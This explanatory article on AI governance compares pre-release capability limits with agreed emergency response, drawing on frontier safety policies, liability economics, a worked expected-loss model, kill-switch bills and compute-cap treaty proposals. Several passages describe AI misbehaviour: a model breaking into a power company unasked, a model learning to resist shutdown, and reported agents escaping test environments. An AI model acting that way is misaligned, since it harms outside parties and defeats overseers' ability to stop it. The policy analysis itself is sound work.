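# Capability limits before release versus agreed emergency response: two ways to guard against catastrophic AI failures

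## What capability limits and emergency response are

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have two main ways to guard against catastrophic failures of AI systems. They can limit what a system is able to do before its release, or agree in advance how to stop it and contain the harm if it fails. Most policies combine the two.

Suppose a company's testers discover before release that its new AI model is very good at breaking into the computers that run electricity networks. The company then keeps the model in-house, retrains it until the skill is gone, or sells it behind filters that block hacking requests, and no intrusion happens.

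Now suppose the testers miss the skill and the company releases the model. A few weeks later, while doing a routine job for a customer, a copy of the model breaks into a regional power company's computer systems without being asked to. The staff who monitor the model's traffic notice, and the duty officer cuts the model off, as required by a plan the company and the government agreed months earlier. Part of a city loses power for the evening before engineers restore it, and the company moves its customers to an older model.

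A capability limit is a rule that a developer must satisfy before release and that keeps an AI system from having or using a given dangerous ability. The developer can hold the model back or remove the ability from it. Successful retraining removes the ability, but a filter leaves it in place, so anyone who gets past the filter can use it. An emergency response plan is an agreement, made before any failure, on what starts the response, who acts, with what powers and by what means. A duty officer's instructions would be part of such a plan. The event or finding that starts the response is the trigger, and keeping the failing system from spreading or doing further harm is containment. Economists and lawyers call measures that act before a failure ex ante and those that act after it ex post.

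### Models, tests and thresholds

The systems at issue are models like those behind chatbots, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. The developer trains a model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights until it predicts well what comes next, then trains it further to answer helpfully and to refuse some requests. Nobody chooses the resulting abilities one at a time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to regulate frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of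 this kind.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model, which allows the developer to withdraw it at any time. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone can download this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Weights can also become public without the developer choosing to publish them, as happened when Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

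Developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds that frontier developers already use: quizzes on dangerous knowledge, long tasks that the model has to carry out by itself, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous beyond what their other tools allow. If a model scores poorly, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

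A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development.

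A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. These policies usually require that if a model has ability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. The developer stops only if it cannot supply Y, so crossing a capability limit seldom means giving up the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven. These counts cover written commitments, which companies may not fully carry out.

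Many of these authors worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Zhang and colleagues mean a large event, in which an AI evades its makers and gathers resources to copy itself and amass power. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), covers much smaller events. (It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write AI.) It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents, systems that act by themselves through software tools, take significant actions that nobody instructed and so breach the limits their operator set. Such an incident may harm no outsider. The break-in at the power company would count as a control incident, and it would become a loss of control if the duty officer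 cut the model off and the model kept going.

### Four phases of an emergency

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which the country already applies to natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues fit measures for AI into each phase.

| Phase | Aim | Measures for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Make an emergency less likely and prepare for one | Attach safeguards to capability thresholds; set up channels between developers and authorities |
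| Warn | Detect an emergency as early as possible | Evaluate models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for rogue copies of a model |
| Respond | Contain the emergency and limit harm | Suspend or restrict access to the model; fix the flaw; report to the authorities |
| Recover | Learn from the emergency and improve the plan | Investigate without assigning blame; revise safeguards; rehearse past incidents |

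American computer-security teams use a similar scheme. Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, listed its steps in a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. He thinks each step needs rethinking when the target of an attack is a model or an autonomous agent. Staff at Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assume that incidents are inevitable and ask for controls that limit damage as well as controls that prevent it. They worry that responders often cannot see why an AI system did what it did, and so may misjudge how far the trouble reaches and suspend far more than they need to.

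Capability limits belong to the "prevent" phase, and shutting a model down belongs to "respond". Zhang and colleagues suggest that frontier safety policies could make up part of "prevent" and "warn". The "recover" row is oddly narrow, because all three of its measures help the developer do better next time and none restores power or compensates people for their losses.

### Three meanings of resilience

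That gap is one reason to be careful with the word "resilience", which can refer to three separate things. In the power-company case, it might mean that the safeguards inside the system hold, because the model resists misuse and runs on a network with no outside connection. It might mean that society absorbs the harm, because the electricity network has spare lines and fast repair crews, so the power is out for an hour instead of a week. Or it might mean that the developer and the government can respond, because they have people on call who have practised cutting a model off.

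A policy can have any one of these without the others. For example, once a model's weights are public, someone can remove its internal safeguards, and the duty officer can't shut down the copies. Responders can only act indirectly, such as by asking the firms that rent out computing power to cut off whoever is running them. The spare lines on the power grid still work as well as before.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between changing what AI can do and adjusting to it. They trace harm along five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm follows, and then wider damage. "Capability-modifying" measures act on development or spread, while "adaptation" measures take existing abilities and their spread as given and act on the three later steps. In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick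 a company's staff into giving away access. The company can adapt by making staff contact details harder to find, training people to spot the emails, or keeping some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that happens anyway.

A capability limit is capability-modifying, while emergency response is partly capability-modifying and partly adaptation. Restoring power and compensating customers is adaptation, but cutting off a model changes who has access to it, and Bernardi and colleagues count removing access as a measure against spread. Treating "adaptation" as another name for emergency response therefore leaves out the shutdown, which is the part that legislators now argue about. Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" as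 society's capacity to adapt, and of their terms it comes closest to the capacity to respond, though it is broader and often slower. Their examples of past adaptation include the speed limits and safety campaigns that helped bring down pedestrian deaths.

### Where the two approaches overlap

Before the model goes on sale, engineers have to build an off switch, test it and make sure the model cannot disable it, so that the duty officer can cut the model off after the break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work the same way. They list building the means to block or terminate agents under "Prepare" and using them under "Respond". The useful wider category is the built-in requirement, which is any property a system must have before release. It includes capability limits, safety margins (a gap between what the tests show and the level that would be dangerous) and working means of shutdown.

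Zhang and colleagues compare capability limits to fire-resistant building codes and emergency response to fire escapes, and say they care more about the codes. The analogy illustrates prevention and rescue well, although a fire escape is also part of the building and is usually there because the code requires it. The main difference between the safeguards is that an off switch does nothing until somebody notices a failure and decides to act, while a capability limit works without anyone noticing a failure.

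Capability evaluations can serve both approaches, because a result that leads a developer to hold back a model can also trigger an emergency response before anything has gone wrong. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government set such "red lines" in advance, so that officials know when to activate their plans.

A limit that applies only at release can come too late, as the same paper's loss-of-control scenario shows. In that scenario, the developer uses the model internally for its own AI research because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so otherwise. The model gets faster at improving AI and learns to resist shutdown, which could happen before any customer uses it. This is the reason for thresholds like OpenAI's "Critical" level that apply during development.

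### From proposals to emergency powers, 2023–2026

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, and base deployment decisions on the risks found. They also wanted monitoring after release, and thought self-regulation would probably be inadequate without government powers, possibly including licensing. Companies acted before governments did. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Four more companies later made the same promise, and twelve of the twenty had published policies by December 2025.

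In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing the difficulty of stopping while others carry on. By then California had made some of the practice law. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Work on emergency response started later and got less attention from companies. When Wasil and colleagues wrote about it in July 2024, the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI. Besides loss of control, they considered a foreign actor stealing a model's weights and users bypassing a public model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. They recommended a dedicated federal unit, a staffed hotline and regular drills. China's official plans went further. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes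 and infectious diseases, and a standards committee issued response guidelines for generative AI in September 2025.

In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government assess the most advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, two members of the House responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

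In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents, which four developers disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, though he sells security services and does not list the cases. These incidents happened during training or testing, before most capability limits apply.

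By mid-September the Senate had bills for both approaches, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Kennedy's is a second kill-switch bill, while Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright, which is about as strict as a capability limit can get. Neither had a date for a vote. The House kill-switch bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) thinks the kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what the order would turn off, and when it would be justified.

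## Deciding how much to rest on each

A government with limited staff and political support has to decide how much of its protection against AI catastrophes should come from capability limits and how much from emergency response. Since the 1970s economists have studied a similar choice between regulating a dangerous activity in advance and relying on liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Their results carry over to AI only partly, because the threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful before anything goes wrong, while an emergency response limits the damage once something has.

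### Regulation and liability

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared safety regulation with liability for harm in two papers that journals published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between them: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims might fail to sue it, and what each system costs to run.

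Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) models the first three mathematically. A company spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society is best off when the company picks the x that minimises x + p(x)·h. A company that fears only lawsuits instead minimises x + p(x)·s·min(h, a), where s is the chance that victims sue and a is the company's assets, which limit what it can pay. If an accident would do $100 million of harm, the company has $20 million and victims sue half the time, the company plans as though an accident cost $10 million, so it takes less care than it should.

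A regulator can get around this by ordering a level of care directly. In Shavell's model, though, the regulator knows only how risks are spread across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average company, so it requires too much care from safe companies and too little from dangerous ones.

Using both a standard and liability usually works better than using either alone. The standard sets a minimum, and the most dangerous companies take more care than it requires because they fear large claims. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability, which saves the safe companies some money. But if companies are so poor or so hard to sue that the threat of lawsuits never makes any of them exceed the minimum, liability adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard it would have set without it.

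Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) recommend using both for a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper whose final version came out in 1990. Their argument holds even if companies can pay damages and victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. The court sets that standard after the accident, so the company has to guess it beforehand. If it can guess fairly precisely, a little extra care greatly lowers its chance of losing in court, so it tends to take too much. If it has almost no idea, extra care barely changes its chances, so it takes too little. A legal minimum raises every company's level of care, so it helps only where companies were taking too little. Here too the regulator should set the minimum below the ideal level, because fear of losing in court will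 lead companies to take the remaining care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published version under the same title, found that the argument needs one more mild assumption.

Kolstad and colleagues think regulation may have to work alone when no lawsuit could succeed. Catastrophic AI failures fit their example well: a harm so new that its consequences are unclear, though people suspect they could be catastrophic.

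### How AI fits the conditions

Liability works best when the company knows its own risks. AI developers know more about their models than governments do, but often not enough. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations points to problems that surfaced only after release, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users and people getting around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. Testers can also miss what a model will do after someone strips out its safeguards, which can be done for as little as $200. The think tank concludes that governments should decide before development which systems are too risky to build.

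Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the harm that companies don't. Regulation then has a further advantage if the companies would have underestimated the danger. Governments may know more than AI developers about the danger from biological weapons, because their intelligence agencies have information about who wants such weapons that a developer can't easily find out.

Developers' limited ability to pay is a bigger problem. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for accidents* that companies often cause harm far greater than their assets, and he lists safety regulation and minimum asset requirements among the remedies. An AI-assisted pandemic could do more harm than any developer could pay for. Victims might also struggle to show which model the attackers used, especially if the attackers ran a downloaded copy on their own computers.

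Money also can't undo every harm, and in the worst loss-of-control scenarios nobody would be left to sue. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* analyses activities where victims can affect their own exposure to the risk and compensation can only be partial, as after a death. Negligence liability alone gives poor results for these activities, and the best policy may add regulation.

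The economics favours rules in advance for catastrophic risks, but leaves more room for lawsuits over smaller harms. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows what happened and the developer can pay. Shavell cites estimates that legal costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, but those costs arise only when someone has suffered harm, while a regulator costs money every year.

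In all of these models, the harm is done once an accident happens, so containment plays no role. A policy for AI also has to account for the chance that someone stops the system before it causes the worst harm it could.

### A model of both measures

A short formula can show how a capability limit and an emergency response combine:

expected loss = p × (1 − q·e) × L × (1 − c·(1 − k))

The values in this table are invented, and they serve only to show how the parts fit together.

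| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a dangerous failure in a year, with no limit in force | 5% |
| q | Compliance: the share of the danger that comes from developers who keep to the limit | 0.9 |
| e | Share of failures the limit prevents when developers keep to it | 0.8 |
| L | Loss if nobody contains the failure | 100 |
| c | Chance that the emergency response works | 0.392 |
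| k | Share of the loss that remains when the response works | 0.1 |

The chance that the response works, c, is the product of three chances: that someone detects the failure in time, that someone gives the order, and that the shutdown works. In the power-company case, these depend on the monitoring staff, the duty officer and the off switch. If their chances are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, c is 0.392, so the response fails more often than it works even though each step looks fairly reliable by itself.

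| Policy | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Limit alone | 1.4 |
| Response alone | 3.24 |
| Both | 0.91 |

The limit prevents 72% of failures (0.9 × 0.8), while the response prevents about 35% of the loss (0.392 × 0.9). The limit is the better single measure as long as q·e is larger than c·(1 − k), which here means q above about 0.44. The average q can mislead, because the developers least likely to comply may also be the most likely to cause a failure.

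Repairing one step of the response also helps only a little, because the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a kill-switch law guaranteed that someone would give the order, the chance of a successful response would rise from 0.392 to 0.49, and the expected loss with the response alone would fall from 3.24 to 2.80. The staff would still miss three failures in ten, and three in ten shutdowns would not work.

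The expected loss of 0.91 with both measures is probably too low. It is based on the assumption that the response works equally well on every failure, including those that got past the limit. But if testers missed a skill before release, the staff watching the model afterwards may not know to look for it either. If the chance of detecting such failures in time drops from 0.7 to 0.35, the expected loss with both measures rises to 1.15.

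Each measure also saves less when the other is in place. The response saves 1.76 a year by itself but only 0.49 with the limit in place. The limit saves 3.6 by itself and 2.33 with the response in place. Similarly, Shavell found, as did Kolstad and colleagues, that a regulator can set a lower standard when lawsuits also keep companies careful. The mechanism here is different, because a response reduces the harm from failures but does nothing to make companies careful.

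### When a rescue makes developers careless

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else is expected to limit the damage, and the standard example is insurance. Shavell explains that if an insurer can't observe how careful its customer is, full cover would leave the customer with hardly any reason to be careful, so insurers typically sell partial cover instead. Fear of this effect delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union never allowed it. Shavell thinks that selling it does more good than harm in the basic models, except where the injurer pays less than the harm it caused, which would include catastrophic AI failures.

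A government-funded emergency response is a bit like free insurance. In the model, the response multiplies the expected loss by about 0.65, so it does more harm than good if it raises p by a factor of more than 1/0.65, which means from 5% to above about 7.7%. This threshold is the same with or without a capability limit.

Carelessness could also reduce compliance. With both measures in place, the emergency response stops being worthwhile if it lowers q from 0.9 to below about 0.71. At that point the expected loss is 1.4, the same as with the limit alone.

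Shavell's analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much less careful the prospect of rescue would make an AI developer. A rise in p of more than half would be a large effect, and developers also have reasons to be careful that an emergency response doesn't remove. A company whose model blacks out a city will lose customers and may face prosecution, even if the response is quick.

How much an agreed response weakens a developer's incentive to be careful also depends on what the developer could pay. Suppose a developer would owe 100 after an uncontained failure and 10 after a contained one. If it has assets of 100, the response makes failure much cheaper for it. If it has assets of only 10, it loses everything in both cases, so the response gives it no new reason to be careless, though it already had too little reason to be careful. Governments could reduce the problem by billing developers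 for the response as well as for the remaining harm, but this works only on developers who can pay.

### Failures nobody can undo, and benefits nobody gets

An emergency response cannot help if the model resists shutdown, its weights are already public, or the harm is complete before anyone notices. In these cases c is 0. With the same invented numbers, the response alone leaves the expected loss at 5, and adding it to the limit leaves the loss at 1.4.

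Most policies have to deal with both reversible and irreversible failures. Suppose that one failure in ten is irreversible and causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. The expected loss with no protection is 9.5, and more than half of it comes from the rare irreversible failures. The emergency response reduces the expected loss to 7.9, or by about 17%, compared with 35% before. If the capability limit works equally well against both kinds of failure, it still reduces the expected loss by 72%.

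Capability limits also forgo the benefits of unreleased models, which should be measured on the same scale as the losses from failures. In the base case, a limit alone is worth having if it forgoes less than 3.6 a year in benefits. If an emergency response is already in place, that threshold drops to 2.33, so a limit that forgoes 3 a year would be worthwhile only without a response. For irreversible failures, the response makes no difference and the threshold stays at 3.6.

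### The case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, defends "capability restraint", which means slowing or steering AI development and is broader than a limit that applies at release. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that people could lose control of it for good if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next generation safe. In his view, someone who accepts that this is realistic and still rejects restraint is, in effect, planning to die in those scenarios. In the model's terms, he is concerned with failures where L is enormous and c is close to 0.

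Carlsmith thinks two countries can both hold back from racing to build superintelligence without outside enforcement, as long as each expects the other to hold back. This contradicts the usual objection that each country will race whatever the others do. In his example, a country that rushes runs a 50% risk of human extinction, compared with 60% if its rival gets there first and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has reason to rush too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well be worse than sharing the future with the rival. He adds that this fails if a government doesn't believe in the risk at all.

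Carlsmith takes the downsides of delay seriously and discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today. Safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, and some of them die each year without it. Bostrom concludes that a pause of more than a few years is usually not in their interest, even if the initial risk is very high, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

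Carlsmith turns this into a yearly test. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both, another year of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. If a year of safety research lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, the delay passes. If earlier research has used up the easy gains and another year would only lower the risk from 3.05% to 3%, it fails. He expects restraint to pass for at least a few years, and he criticises advocates who want it to continue until there is a formal proof of safety.

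This calculation assumes that governments can start and stop a pause sensibly, but Carlsmith says they may not. He worries that an international pause would concentrate power or hand the lead to authoritarian governments, and that badly run restraint could cause a backlash. He is therefore least sure of q, especially between countries, and is more hopeful about rules within one country.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, go further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring of computer chips that would let governments stop frontier AI development worldwide, rather than a way to shut down a single model. Barnett and Scher hope this would lead to a "Halt", possibly lasting decades,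 and a 2025 proposal that Scher co-wrote sets out a treaty to bring one about.

They compare four futures and rate the risks of each using their own judgement. They rate a Halt "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, and "mid" for locking in a bad political order. They rate continuing with light regulation "high" for both loss of control and misuse. They list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback of a Halt, so the low ratings seem to describe a Halt that governments have already achieved. In the formula, that is like setting q near 1 before comparing the options.

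MIRI's researchers also doubt that society can protect itself by adapting. They expect biological weapons to remain easier to make than to defend against, which would keep L high however much governments spend on defence. *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. If q is falling, the limit may no longer work by the time a government has proof of danger.

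### The case for resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner also starts from the idea that q falls over time, but she draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She is responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that attackers could use AI to cause catastrophes, but objects that any given ability rapidly gets cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Controlling an ability such as helping a novice make smallpox would therefore require watching more and more people, with less and less success.

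Suppose q starts at 0.9 and halves each year as the ability gets cheaper. After one year it is 0.45, just above the break-even point of 0.44. After two years it is 0.225, and the limit prevents fewer than a fifth of failures.

Shutdown doesn't help once copies of a model are everywhere, so Toner proposes reducing the loss. She calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". She says governments should use it to strengthen the computer security of power and water companies, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. All of these reduce L in the formula. With q at 0.225 and c at 0, if adaptation cuts L from 100 to 40, the expected loss falls from 4.1 to 1.64 a year.

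Toner still wants some restriction. Keeping the newest models private for a while and testing to learn early which abilities are coming both lengthen the buffer. She also admits that the buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive within a few years.

Her argument conflicts with Carlsmith's less than it might seem to. She says it doesn't cover loss of control, where she is much less confident that people can adapt. She also separates limits on a fixed ability from limits on the most advanced systems at any given time, which still need huge numbers of chips and are much easier to track. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with the most advanced systems and sets aside misuse such as bioweapons. Policymakers would do better to run the calculation separately for each kind of failure than to look for one answer for all of AI.

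Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of limits in general. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by a few months at most, so restrictions gain very little time. Keeping restrictions effective would mean licensing models, limiting open-weight ones, and perhaps controlling what researchers may publish. Enforcing nuclear agreements took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the scarcity of enriched uranium made it easier.

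Skeptics of capability limits also think people underestimate the benefits that limits prevent. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. A limit that looked reasonable at the time would have sacrificed large benefits if it had lasted.

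Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were protecting. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended. It is less clear whether this history carries over to biology. They argue that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get. But protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer than patching software, which can be done within days of someone finding a flaw.

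The weakest point in their case, which they raise themselves, is that resilience needs many agencies, local governments and companies to work together, and they think the US government has been poor at this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier to arrange. They dispute q and the cost of the limit, but admit that the money and organisation needed to reduce L are mostly missing.

### The case for more of both

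Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention matters most for existential risk, but argues that further work on response may achieve more than further work on prevention because response has had much less work so far. Even prevention that worked 99% of the time would let some failures through.

The model shows how this could be true. Starting from the base case with both measures, raising compliance from 0.9 to 1 lowers the expected loss by 0.26, while raising each of the three steps of the response to 0.9 lowers it by 0.42. The limit still accounts for most of the reduction in expected loss, but more can still be gained by improving the response. That holds only where a response can work at all, because if c is stuck at 0, effort spent on the response is wasted.

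Mengesha argues that emergency response is neglected because companies pay for preparations while everyone benefits, so each company would rather let the others prepare. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups of players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and agencies file their plans for given emergencies. Mengesha makes a good case that response is neglected but a weaker one that it is the best use of the next dollar, because the paper doesn't estimate what the registry would cost or how far it would raise c.

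## Setting a capability limit and building it in

No one can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so a capability limit has to be based on something a developer can measure and an inspector can check. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the abilities shown in tests, the text the model learns from, and what people can do with the finished model. When a limit applies earlier in development, people know less about the model it restricts.

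### Computing power

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate the total, called training compute, before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. A regulator can compare that estimate with the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers a law covers because nobody can test a model before it exists.

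| Rule | Training compute | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes a "systemic risk", so the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model, and a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it |
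| US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its training plans and safety tests to the government |

The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, and New York has passed a law that uses California's figure. None of these rules forbids training a model above the threshold. Crossing it only brings duties, and in the EU a developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to warrant them. Compute thresholds impose little burden because developers already track how much compute they use and small companies rarely come near the limit.

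Compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 10^23 four years later, far below the EU's line. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can also improve its results without a larger training run. And a small model with detailed knowledge of viruses may be more dangerous than a large one that writes good poetry, which helps explain why the 2023 order set a line a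 thousand times lower for biology models.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. Most agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model is too risky, but they disagreed about using it to pick out models that need a closer look. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), support for this use averaged 0.79 among participants outside the private sector and −0.17 among those in it. Some private-sector participants work for companies whose models would get that closer look, though companies also know best how easily a developer can stay just under a compute threshold.

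### A treaty to cap training

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to turn the compute threshold into a ban. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones of that size.

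The proposed cap is this low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and its proponents would rather stop too early. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control everyone who runs it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 running non-stop would take about two years to reach the 10^24 cap. They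 would pass 10^22 in about a week, though, so hidden clusters could still do some of the medium-sized training that the treaty is meant to monitor.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Otherwise, if the threefold yearly improvement continued, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 under the 10^24 cap after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan, because work that needs only a notebook and a few permitted experiments is harder to detect than a data centre's power and cooling.

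Scher and colleagues list many doubts about their proposed treaty. Governments aren't yet worried enough to sign. A country that left the treaty would still have its chips and might build superintelligence before others could react, and a new approach to AI that needed little compute would fall outside the caps. The treaty would also sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, and create monitoring powers that governments could abuse. They think the present course carries more risk of authoritarian control than the treaty does, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures.

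*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes much looser caps. He would allow 10^27 FLOP in total, a thousand times the treaty's limit, and would cap the speed of running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Controls built into chips could enforce the caps by blocking connections to unapproved chips or by stopping a chip when its licence runs out. Aguirre admits that the caps will apply to smaller clusters as chips improve, and that better algorithms may force governments to lower them.

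### Tested abilities

A rule can avoid the stand-in problem by restricting abilities themselves. The developer starts with a way that a model could cause a catastrophe, works out which ability the model would need, and sets a capability threshold for it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR reproduces, if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could stay under the threshold by being only slightly more helpful than the last. A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering work without a human.

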